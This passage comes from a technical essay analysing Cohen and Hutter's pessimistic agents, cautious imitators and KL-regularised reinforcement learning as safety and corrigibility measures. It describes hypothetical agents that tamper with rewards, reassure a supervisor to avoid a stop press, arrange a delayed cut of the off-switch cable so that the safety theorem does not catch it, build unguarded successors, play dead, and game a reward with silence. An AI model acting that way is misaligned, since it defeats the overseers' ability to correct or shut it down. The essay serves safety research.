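$$Y_t=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to their weights. It then works out $X_t$, the value of following that mentor policy in that world-model.
4. It draws a random number $Z_t$ above 0, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. If $X_t>Y_t+Z_t$, or if $Y_t=0$, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent takes the action that $\pi^\beta$ prescribes.

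A handover lasts one step, and then the agent repeats the procedure. The proofs require $Z_t$ to be close to 0 some of the time, so that even a slight advantage for the mentor can lead to a handover, and above 1 some of the time, so that the agent continues to take some actions itself.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent has four world-models and two possible plans, and following the mentor is worth 0.65 under every hypothesis.

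| World-model | Weight | Combined weight | Novel plan | Familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

An agent that maximised expected reward would take the novel plan, which is worth 0.818 on average. With $\beta=0.85$, the pessimistic agent does the same. The combined weight of A and B exceeds 0.85, so the agent ignores C and D, and the novel plan's worst value under A and B is 0.80. The mentor's value of 0.65 is lower, so no value of $Z_t$ leads to a handover.

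With $\beta=0.95$, C joins the set and the novel plan's worst value falls to 0.10. The agent switches to the familiar plan, which makes $Y_t=0.60$. The mentor is better by 0.05, so the agent hands over only if $Z_t$ is below 0.05. If $Z_t$ is uniform between 0 and 2, the chance of this is 2.5 per cent, or about once in 40 steps. The rest of the time, the agent follows the familiar plan itself. Without a familiar plan, the chance of a handover would be 27.5 per cent per step. The agent is certain to hand over only when every available plan has a worst value of 0.

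A demonstration by the mentor can change the outcome. Suppose the mentor starts on the novel plan and gets a result to which C assigned one-eighth the probability that the other models did. C's weight drops from 0.08 to 0.011, and the combined weight of A and B rises to 0.968. A and B alone now exceed 0.95, so the agent takes the novel plan itself.

### Catching up with the mentor

The performance theorems assume that the true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's true policy $\pi^m$ are among the agent's hypotheses, and that the true reward never falls below some fixed positive number. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of a handover at step $t$. For every fixed $\beta$, with probability one,

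$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\big)\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_t\to 0 .$$

The first result is mentor-level performance, and the second means that the agent almost stops asking.

The proof starts from the result that, in the long run, each world-model either loses all its weight or makes predictions that match the true environment, given the agent's actual behaviour. Eventually the set $\mathcal M_t^\beta$ contains only models that match, so even the most pessimistic of them predicts the agent's own results correctly.

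Suppose the mentor would do better than the agent by a fixed margin at infinitely many steps. At those steps, the agent has some chance of drawing the true world-model, the true mentor policy, and a $Z_t$ smaller than the margin, and this chance doesn't shrink to zero because the weights of the true hypotheses don't. The agent therefore keeps handing control to the mentor, sometimes for several steps in a row, and its models learn to predict what happens when the mentor acts for any number of steps $k$. If the mentor's advantage came from the next $k$ steps, the agent would copy those steps, since it picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. So for every $k$, the advantage must come from rewards more than $k$ steps away. But those rewards are worth at most $\gamma^k$, which falls below the margin when $k$ is large enough, contradicting the assumption.

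Queries become rare for a related reason. Eventually no pair of hypotheses that keeps a positive weight predicts that the mentor would do appreciably better than the agent, so even a small $Z_t$ prevents a handover. As with Mentee, the total number of queries can still be infinite. Cohen and Hutter prove only that $Y_t=0$ causes finitely many handovers.

The argument doesn't say when this will happen, and its details suggest that the wait could be extremely long. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a margin of 0.07, the proof has to push the mentor's advantage about 350 steps into the future, so it relies on about 350 consecutive chance handovers. If each has a probability of 2.5 per cent, the probability of such a run is about $10^{-560}$. Ebtekar and Cohen list the lack of convergence rates as one weakness of this design. Their own agent avoids the problem by giving mentors long uninterrupted turns.

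### The first time something happens

The safety theorem is about events. An event $E$ is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens when the record up to and including the latest action belongs to the set. The designer first fixes limits on computing time and memory, and the agent's world-models are all the environments that a program can simulate within those limits. Then, for any event that a program can check within somewhat tighter limits,

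$$P(\text{the agent itself ever causes }E\text{ for the first time})\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

The constant $c_E$ is positive and depends on the event. The bound covers the agent's whole life, and the designer can make it as small as they like by moving $\beta$ towards 1, but the required $\beta$ depends on the event. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, therefore states that for any given novel event that a mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid causing it.

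The proof imagines a world-model $\mu_E$ that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward for ever.

1. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the ratio of their weights at its starting value, which is $c_E$.
2. Bad luck can reduce the weight of the true model, but the chance that it ever falls to one $n$th of its starting value is at most $1/n$.
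3. The models outside $\mathcal M_t^\beta$ have a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$. Whenever $\mu_E$ has more than that, it must be in the set.
4. As long as $\mu_E$ is in the set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst value of 0. The agent prefers any action with a positive worst value. If there is none, then $Y_t=0$ and the mentor chooses.

The agent can therefore break a precedent only if the weight of $\mu$ falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$, and the bound limits the probability of that. The proof shows slightly more than the theorem states, because the guarantee depends only on how low the weight of $\mu$ ever falls. A $\beta$ high enough for one event also covers every other event whose constant is at least as large, simultaneously and with the same probability.

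The required values of $\beta$ are extremely close to 1. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight with every extra bit of program length, the true environment takes 1,000 bits, and the check for $E$ adds 10. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, $\beta$ has to begin with 306 nines. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for an initial period, and the agent could use the resulting weights as its new prior. If that raised the weight of the true model to one half, a $\beta$ of about 0.999995 would be enough. The initial period doesn't improve $c_E$, though, because no evidence can distinguish $\mu$ from $\mu_E$ before $E$ happens. An event that takes 100 bits to check would still need a $\beta$ that begins with 32 nines. Ebtekar and Cohen's later bound does not depend on the complexity of the environment, and they describe the 2020 bound as looser for that reason.

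Two corollaries matter for corrigibility. The first is that as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1, provided that a program can check within the limits whether the mentor would ever take it. The second is that, with the same probability as in the theorem, no plan has a positive worst value at the moment when it first causes $E$, so causing $E$ is useless to the agent as a means to reward.

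### Forging a reward

Pessimism can also discourage tampering at much lower values of $\beta$. In the earlier example of the wire that carries the reward, AIXI tests whether a forged "yes" earns reward, because that plan has the highest expected reward. A pessimistic agent with both the signal model and the judgement model in its set instead compares the plans by their worst-case totals. It works honestly because that plan's worst-case total is 80, compared with 79.2 for the test and 0 for seizing the wire at once.

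However, the test scores only 0.8 less than honest work, because the agent gives up that much reward during the test step. If it gave up no reward, the two would tie. Cohen and Hutter give a version of this argument without numbers. They call it informal and say that, in the spirit of pessimism, people should take the worry about tampering more seriously than the reassurance.

### Is disabling the off-switch a first?

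If nobody has ever disabled the off-switch, the theorem seems to apply directly. Suppose a camera shows the switch's cable, and let $E$ be "the camera shows that the cable is cut". If the agent cuts the cable with its own robot arm, $\mu_E$ predicts at most one more step of reward, worth no more than 0.01 when $\gamma=0.99$, so almost any other plan is better.

But suppose the agent books an electrician who will cut the cable 100 steps later. Under $\mu_E$, rewards stay normal until then, and 100 steps of full reward are worth $1-0.99^{100}=0.63$. That is more than a familiar plan worth 0.60, so the agent may well make the booking. When the camera shows the cut cable, every possible action completes the event, so all actions have a worst value of 0 and the mentor takes over. The theorem is satisfied because the mentor is in control when $E$ first happens, even though the agent arranged it.

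Designers can close this gap by instead considering the event "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to a cut cable", which happens when the agent makes the booking. Cohen and Hutter say the theorem covers catastrophes nobody can recognise immediately, and even ones nobody knows how to describe. That is true as long as some program could check for them within the designer's limits. To check whether a booking will probably lead to a cut cable, the program would have to simulate many possible futures at every step, which takes far more computing time than checking a camera image.

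The guarantee also depends on the mentor's history. If the mentor once disconnected the switch for maintenance, the guarantee no longer covers disconnecting it. A more precise event, such as "somebody disconnects the switch without a work order", is still unprecedented, but if it takes 20 more bits to describe, $1-\beta$ has to be about a million times smaller. The guarantee can also cover repeat occurrences, since "the switch stops working for the second time" is itself an event. For Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, covering the tenth occurrence as well as the first requires a penalty $L$ about 120 times as large. The corollary about the mentor's actions rules out only what the mentor would *never* do, so it doesn't rule out disconnecting the switch if the mentor might do so once in a thousand cases.

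If nobody has pressed the stop button before, the first press is unprecedented, and every action after it completes a new event. The agent then hands control to the mentor with high probability, however confident it is about its task. The mentor can count on only one step of control, because a single positive reward refutes the world-model that predicted zero reward for ever. If the supervisors withhold all reward, that model keeps fitting the data and the mentor stays in control. Practice drills weaken the effect, because later presses are no longer unprecedented.

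The same world-model has a bad effect before the press, because it predicts zero reward afterwards and so gives the agent a reason to prevent the press. Suppose the supervisor will press the button at the next step with probability one half unless the agent offers reassurance, as it has often done before. If normal operation is worth 0.60, the worst-case value is about 0.30 for keeping quiet and 0.60 for offering reassurance. The agent therefore reassures the supervisor, whether or not reassurance is warranted. The theorem rules out new ways of preventing a press but not familiar ones, so this agent does not meet the 2015 requirement that an agent have no incentive to prevent a press.

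Ebtekar and Cohen warn that an agent of this type might create a successor without the safeguard, and that a mentor who then takes over the original may be unable to stop the successor. Creating a successor counts as unprecedented only if the mentor has never built anything similar.

### When the handovers have died away

The protection against unprecedented events avoids the problem of fully updated deference because the ratio of the agent's posterior weights on $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ stays the same until $E$ happens. If the cable has not been cut after a billion steps, the agent is still as wary of a cut cable as it was at the start.

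Everyday correction is less secure. The mentor acts only when the agent's rule calls for it and cannot interrupt. Suppose people have often told the agent to drop one job and start another, and mentors have sometimes ignored such orders to finish the job, so neither response is unprecedented. If ignoring the order has a worst-case value of 0.62, and obeying it or following the mentor is worth 0.60, the agent ignores the order and does not consult the mentor. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* describes a corrigible system as one that avoids doing too much damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals. The pessimistic agent comes close to meeting the condition on damage, but it asks less and less often.

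The agent has no direct motive to avoid handovers. It chooses $\pi^\beta$ as if it would always act by itself, so a future handover never counts as a loss. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent, which shares this feature, with one that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. The second agent would not spend resources to protect itself from the button. However, if it learned that its operator would scrap it for continuing to run after a press, it might play dead, and it might then seek power to make itself less vulnerable. They expect their design to be more robust because the handover has an internal trigger and the mentor can then redirect the agent or shut it down. The same reasoning seems to apply to the 2020 agent, but neither paper proves it.

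### How far above the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent beats its mentor in one toy case. At each step there are two actions, heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of 1/2. The mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, so it averages 0.75. For any $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability one.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the proof guarantees only about 50.07 per cent heads, which means an average reward of 0.7503. An agent that understood the game would choose heads every time and get an average reward of 1. The pessimistic agent may well do that, but there is no proof that it does.

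The example also shows that the safety theorem offers little assurance about gradual change. Suppose an observer watches the actions and tries to decide whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. The observer would probably never become 99 per cent certain of a bias if the mentor made every choice, but becomes certain with probability one when the agent is in charge. For a high enough $\beta$, the mentor probably makes the choice that takes the observer past 99 per cent, but only after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to that point. Similarly, an agent could take a long series of familiar steps towards a disaster and leave the last one to an unsuspecting mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that a mentor inherits the effects of earlier actions, and say that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event.

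Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent could be more capable than its mentor. With hardly any pessimism, it would be close to optimal by its own beliefs, and they think people fall well short of that. Unless performance drops suddenly as $\beta$ rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do somewhat better than a human mentor. They also suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given what those people have seen. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns.

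The safety theorem needs a much higher $\beta$ than 0.99, but for patterns that people can test repeatedly, reaching it takes fewer extra observations than one might expect. Suppose a pattern and a coincidence start out equally likely, and each observation is twice as probable if the pattern is real. It takes 7 observations to reach 99 per cent confidence, 18 to reach 0.999995, and 1,017 to reach a $\beta$ with 306 nines. An agent with plenty of data could therefore be extremely cautious and still learn a great deal.

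### The price of a higher β

That calculation leaves out the hypothesis that the pattern has held so far and is about to end in disaster. The safety theorem shows how often this hypothesis must make the agent defer to the mentor. "It is now step 5,000" is an event that has never happened before, and every action the agent could take at step 5,000 causes it, so the theorem can hold only if the mentor acts at that step. The same applies to every step whose number is at least as easy to describe as the disaster the designer wants to rule out.

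In Ebtekar and Cohen's encoding, a typical number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2(n+1)$ bits to describe. If we ignore constants that depend on the programming language, this gives the length of the initial period in which the mentor must make practically every choice.

| Bits needed to describe the disaster | Steps the mentor must take at the start | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
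| 10 | 37 | under a minute |
| 20 | 6,500 | 2 hours |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 4 weeks |
| 100 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{18}$ years |

After that, the mentor still has to act at steps with especially simple numbers, such as one million in the two-hour case. The mentor-led period that Cohen and Hutter suggest is therefore necessary. Queries still become rare, as the theorem states, because only finitely many numbers have short descriptions. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a similar problem, since their bound on its safety handovers is proportional to $L$, which has to double with each additional bit in the event's description.

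A higher $\beta$ also rules out useful things that the mentors have never done, such as curing a particular disease. Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent has the same limit, and they suggest giving it more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these mentors are safe.

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later defence of the approach, concedes that an agent cannot act if a plausible model predicts that every action will end badly, and offers several remedies. With more demonstrations, any model that remains plausible must predict that some actions are fine, which helps with familiar actions but not with new ones. Designers could make the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as "am I telling a lie right now?", and leave it otherwise neutral about risk. This should greatly reduce the problem, and designers could do the same for "am I disabling the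 off-switch?". But they would have to supply examples of the behaviour they want to prevent, which gives up the advantage of not having to define it. Another option is to make the dangerous models more complex, so that the agent can rule them out with less pessimism.

The last reply is that an overly pessimistic agent would fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. This is fair if a competent mentor is always available to take over. At one step per second, protecting against even a 30-bit disaster would require the mentor to make the decisions day and night for four weeks before the agent did much on its own.

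## Imitating the human and asking when unsure

The pessimistic agent still plans for reward, so it may reassure a supervisor who is about to press the stop button. An agent that only copies its mentor has no reward to protect. It doesn't need a model of the world either, because it only has to predict what the mentor would do next. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an imitator that asks the mentor when its predictions are too uncertain. They prove bounds on how often it asks and on how far events can depart from what the mentor would have brought about. This imitator has a single run, whereas earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the world restarts after each attempt.

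### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a list of policies the mentor may be following, each with a weight. It updates the weights only when the mentor acts, because its own actions are not evidence about the mentor.

1. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that policy and all those above it. Call the kept set $\Pi_t^\alpha$. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and $\alpha=0.1$, it keeps the first two, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98.
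2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it:
$$\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_t^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}).$$
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, $\theta_t$, it hands the step to the mentor.

Suppose two policies remain. One gives action $a$ a probability of 0.9 and action $b$ 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. The cautious imitator takes $a$ with probability 0.5 and $b$ with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.4. If the first policy is the mentor's, an imitator that averaged the two with equal weights would take $b$ three times as often as the mentor. The cautious imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the mentor would, as long as the mentor's policy is among those that remain.

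*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the result, presents this as a way to limit mesa-optimizers, which are parts of a learned system that pursue goals of their own. A hypothesis might predict the mentor perfectly for a year, gain a weight of 0.3, and then predict a harmful act with certainty. An averaging imitator would commit the act with probability 0.3. The cautious imitator gives the act probability zero because the true policy does, and gives every other action probability zero because the bad hypothesis does. It therefore asks the mentor, whose answer refutes the bad hypothesis.

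This protection takes computing time because the imitator has to run every policy in the kept set at every step, and the set can contain up to $1/\alpha$ policies.

### How often the imitator asks

Let $\pi_h$ be the mentor's policy, $w(\pi_h)$ its starting weight and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. If $\pi_h$ is on the list, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi_h)}+12\Big),$$

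and with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi_h)$, the kept set contains $\pi_h$ at every step.

The bound uses a cube because the policies the imitator keeps can make only a finite total of squared errors on the mentor's observed actions, and the imitator observes those actions only when it asks, which adds a third factor of $\theta_t$. As with the other agents that hand over control, the number of queries can be infinite, and a bound on cubes permits more of them than BoMAI's bound on squares. For example, it permits $\theta_t=t^{-0.4}$, at which rate the mentor acts about 6,600 times in the first million steps.

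The bound is very loose. With two actions, $w(\pi_h)=1/1000$ and $\alpha=1/100{,}000$, the true policy stays in the set with probability at least 99 per cent, but the right side of the bound is $4.8\times10^{19}$. At one step per second, the imitator could ask at every step for 1.5 trillion years without exceeding it. If an initial period led by the mentor raised the true policy's weight to one half, designers could use $\alpha=0.005$ for the same 99 per cent, and the 1.5 trillion years would fall to 30 years.

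In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator asked far less often. The mentor works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients. Each restaurant has four yes-or-no features, such as a Michelin star, and the mentor says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits once the recommendations fit some wrong pattern 100 times better than the right one.

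The imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. A client needs a restaurant at three steps in eight, so the mentor handled about 4 per cent of the requests. If the policies start with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is almost no help in estimating the real workload. The example is also easy, because the imitator is told which features matter and the situations repeat.

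### Events the mentor would be unlikely to cause

With probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi_h)$, the true policy stays in the kept set for the imitator's whole life. If it does, the imitator never takes an action that the mentor would never take. Designers do not need to name these actions in advance.

Events that the mentor would cause only rarely are harder to control. The imitator may take the rare action itself, or it may ask and the mentor may take it, so the two probabilities add. In the example with two policies, if the first is the mentor's, $b$ happens with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14 instead of 0.10. Each step raises the probability by a factor of at most $1+\theta_t$, but these factors multiply across steps. If the disagreement persisted, ten $b$'s in a row would be 29 times as likely as under the mentor alone.

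Cohen and colleagues prove a general bound for this case, which also requires that the behavior of the mentor and the environment not depend on who chose earlier actions. Let $P$ be the probability that the mentor, acting alone, would cause a bad event within $t$ steps, and let $s$ be the right side of the query bound. As $P$ tends to zero, so does the probability that the event happens while the true policy stays in the kept set. However, the bound exceeds 1 unless $P$ is below $e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}$. With $s=4.8\times10^{19}$ and 1,000 steps, $P$ would have to be below 1 in $10^{158{,}000{,}000}$. The theorem therefore protects well against events the mentor would never cause, but in practice it gives no assurance about a disaster the mentor would cause once in a billion years.

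### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

An imitator cannot improve on its mentor. A common way to get more capability is to train an agent for reward but penalise it for behaving differently from a familiar base policy $\rho$. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\max_{o}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\rho(a\mid o)} .$$

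Here $a$ is the agent's entire course of future actions and $o$ the entire sequence of observations, so the limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime. If the base policy would follow some course with probability 1/1000 and the agent always follows it, the divergence is $\ln 1000=6.9$ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always follow a course that the base policy would follow once in 22,000 lifetimes, and with 20 nats, one that it would follow once in 485 million. Even with 1 nat, the agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion course to about 6 per cent. The limit completely rules out only courses with probability zero under the base policy, because the divergence would be infinite.

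*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all leading language models of the time as agents of this kind, with a purely predictive model as the base policy. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a paper on planning with learned world-models, calls the method widely used and applies it in the form $\pi(a)\propto\rho(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$, where $\rho$ is the base policy, $u$ is estimated utility and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.1$, an action with a base probability of 1/1000 is chosen with probability 96 per cent if its utility is 1 higher than that of every alternative.

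The base policy is only a prediction of the people whose behaviour designers trust. Training makes KL(trusted‖base) small, which ensures that the base policy gives enough probability to whatever those people do, but hardly penalises it for giving some probability to things they never do. If the base policy gives half a per cent to an action they never take, KL(trusted‖base) is only 0.005. For an agent that copies this base policy exactly, KL(agent‖base) is zero but KL(agent‖trusted) is infinite.

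### Why the penalty fails in new situations

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator $\xi$, which averages all computable policies under the universal prior. Let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time at step $t$. Then for any target value $v$ below the best the agent believes possible, there is a policy $\pi$ that exceeds $v$ and satisfies, in bits,

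$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h_{<t})\big).$$

$U$ is the agent's utility function, and $d$ is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The last term describes the target. Choosing $v$ so that the product is a simple number keeps this term short, though it may lower the target slightly.

The proof uses the same kind of double as the pessimistic agent's safety theorem.

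1. For every hypothesis about the mentor, there is another that agrees with it until $E$ happens and then pursues $U$ almost optimally. Its program is longer by at most the number of bits on the right side of the bound, say $\Delta$.
2. The double therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original and, as in that theorem, no evidence changes the ratio until $E$ happens.
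3. When $E$ happens, at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief is that the mentor will now act like the optimiser. An agent that does so pays at most $\Delta$ bits.

In the pessimistic agent, the double predicts disaster and makes the agent more careful, but here it makes near-optimal pursuit of $U$ look like something the mentor might do. The penalty for a behaviour depends on how simple it is, not on whether any person would behave that way. "Maximise reward" has a short description, and carrying it out may involve seizing the reward channel.

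The agent incurs the penalty $\Delta$ only once. If $\Delta$ is 40 bits, or 28 nats, the average over a million steps is 0.00003 nats per step, which would look negligible to a developer who monitored the penalty per step. A patient agent can also imitate the base policy, without penalty, until something new and simple happens.

More demonstrations barely help. As simple events occur during them and stop being novel, the complexity $K(E)$ of the simplest event $E$ still to come grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after a trillion steps, the event "it is now step ten trillion" has not yet happened and takes few bits to describe.

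The theorem shows that a high-value policy fits within a budget of $\Delta$, so the best policy within that budget must do at least as well. The danger of this best policy depends on two further assumptions: that near-maximal reward requires something like seizing the reward channel, and that the agent is clever enough to find out how. The theorem does not establish whether a budget well below $\Delta$ would be safe.

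Other measures of difference may be worse. Total variation distance limits how much probability the agent can shift between courses of action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its utility function, even if the base policy copies the trusted people perfectly. If the dangerous action is optimal, the agent can take it with some probability even though those people never would.

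### A teacher that says nothing

To look for the effect in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without further training for conversation, played the student and also served as the base policy. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the teacher received that score, between 0 and 1, as its reward. A conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

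The researchers could not find a fixed penalty per token that worked. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent had found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning at all. They instead built a network that could not exceed a given KL budget over the whole conversation. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one of the four because it had not learned to collect much reward.

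The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agents used much of their budget at the start to establish the silence, and maintaining it then took little more. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. In every comparison it usually preferred the teacher with less reward training.

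| Comparison | Less trained teacher judged better | Less trained teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 85% | 71% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 89% | 96% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82% | 86% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total budget, the average divergence per token halved. Agents with a budget of 10 nats were still silent about as often as before, and those with 20 nats were silent more often. This fits the prediction that switching to silence uses up divergence only once, not at every token.

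A budget of 10 nats corresponds to one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the agents stayed within 10 nats of the model but went beyond 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict, though nobody measured the distance from those people.

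The experiment supports part of the theory, because the agents easily redirected an imitator to silence, a simple behaviour that people rarely show. But silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, so the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. It also involved only six agents, one base model and one crude reward, and the teacher's silence was harmless.

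### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The proposed replacement is to use the cautious imitator as the base policy. Let $\rho_\alpha$ give each action the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it. While the true policy is in the kept set, $\rho_\alpha$ never exceeds it, so dividing by $\rho_\alpha$ can only make the divergence larger:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_h).$$

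An agent within 10 nats of $\rho_\alpha$ is therefore also within 10 nats of the real mentor. In the example with two policies, an agent that always takes $b$ has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)=2.3$ nats from $\rho_\alpha$. Its divergence from the average of the two policies is only 1.2 nats, although its divergence from the mentor is 2.3 if the first policy is the mentor's. In a new situation, the double that starts to pursue reward no longer helps the agent, because the true policy is also in the set and gives the optimiser's unusual actions little or no probability.

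Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The second rule forbids any action that the mentor might never take, as far as the agent knows.

Disagreement among the kept policies also adds to the agent's divergence, even though the agent didn't cause it. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 add up to only 0.6, so even the policy closest to $\rho_\alpha$ has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.6)=0.51$ nats. Twenty such steps would exceed a limit of 10 nats. If no action has positive probability under all the kept policies, the divergence is infinite whatever the agent does. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and ideally a mentor takes over when it does.

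No one knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues consider training several models and taking the lowest probability among them. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Models with the same training data and architecture may share a mistake, so their agreement would look like certainty.

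Later work has not closed this gap. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves results about imitation with a KL penalty but assumes that the learner knows the reference policy, so it doesn't address the error of a learned imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model pessimistic and reports that the penalty is then unnecessary. Without the penalty, the win rate rose from 36.0 to 40.8 per cent, while the divergence from the base policy rose from 11.6 to 114. This is a useful result about reward errors, but at a divergence of 114 the base policy rules out very little, so safety depends on the reward model. Cohen's later design with Ebtekar also applies pessimism to rewards and has no imitator.

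### As corrigible as the person

The cautious imitator has no goal that a shutdown would frustrate, so it has no motive to disable its off switch, mislead a supervisor or build an unstoppable successor. Like any imitator, it may do these things if its mentor does. But as long as the mentor's true policy stays in the set of policies the imitator keeps, it never does them by itself more often than the mentor would.

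The imitator also handles a first shutdown order well. Suppose one plausible policy always stops, and another stops half the time and otherwise finishes the job. The imitator stops with probability 0.5, asks with probability 0.5, and never finishes the job without asking. When it asks, the mentor determines the outcome, so designers should choose mentors who obey shutdown orders and have them practise doing so. A mentor who has only demonstrated ordinary work may treat the order as a mistake and carry on.

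In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more broadly that even advanced imitators without this safeguard would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary and note that most of them involve a subroutine inside the imitator. Another difficulty is that there is almost no data on what an ordinary person would do with sudden power over everyone else, and some people would surely abuse it. An ordinary imitator has to guess what a person would do, while the cautious one asks, but the person who answers then has the same power and the same temptation to abuse it.

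Adding reward makes the agent's behaviour depend less on the mentor's character, even with the cautious base policy. If the mentor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring a shutdown order, an agent with a budget of 6.9 nats can raise that chance to certainty in its own behaviour. Keeping it below 10 per cent would require a lifetime budget below 0.37 nats. Only acts that the mentor would never commit are ruled out whatever the budget.

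### Where capability stops

An imitator only matches its mentor's average in the coin game, where the pessimistic agent provably does slightly better than the mentor. An imitator can still be useful, because it may work faster and more cheaply than the mentor, and people can run many copies of it. Designers could also train a new imitator on a mentor who works with copies of the old one. But each round risks losing the true policy, so ten rounds with a 1 per cent risk each could carry a total risk of nearly 10 per cent.

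Readers on the discussion forum LessWrong raised the same limit for the reward-trained agent in comments on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One wrote that the plan works until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that rewards carry over to new cases better than behaviour does. A person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. The counterargument was that anyone who can generalise from past rewards to a new situation can probably also generalise from past "normal behaviour". I find the chess example persuasive, because checking the result takes far less skill than finding the moves.

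Cohen and colleagues accept that their method will not lead to the best possible performance, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The KL budget gives a rough idea of what that could mean. In a predictable environment, selecting the best of $n$ complete attempts by the mentor uses at most $\ln n$ nats. An agent with 10 nats can therefore do at least as well as the best of 22,000 attempts, if it can find that attempt and its reward measures the right thing. For many tasks this would be far above the mentor's usual level. The agent could also produce, with a probability of about 39 per cent, a proof that the mentor would find once in a trillion attempts. The budget rules out only proofs that the mentor would never produce. However, it also lets the agent select an attempt in which the mentor cheats, even if the mentor cheats only once in 22,000 attempts.

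## What the proofs assume about the human, the prior and the machine

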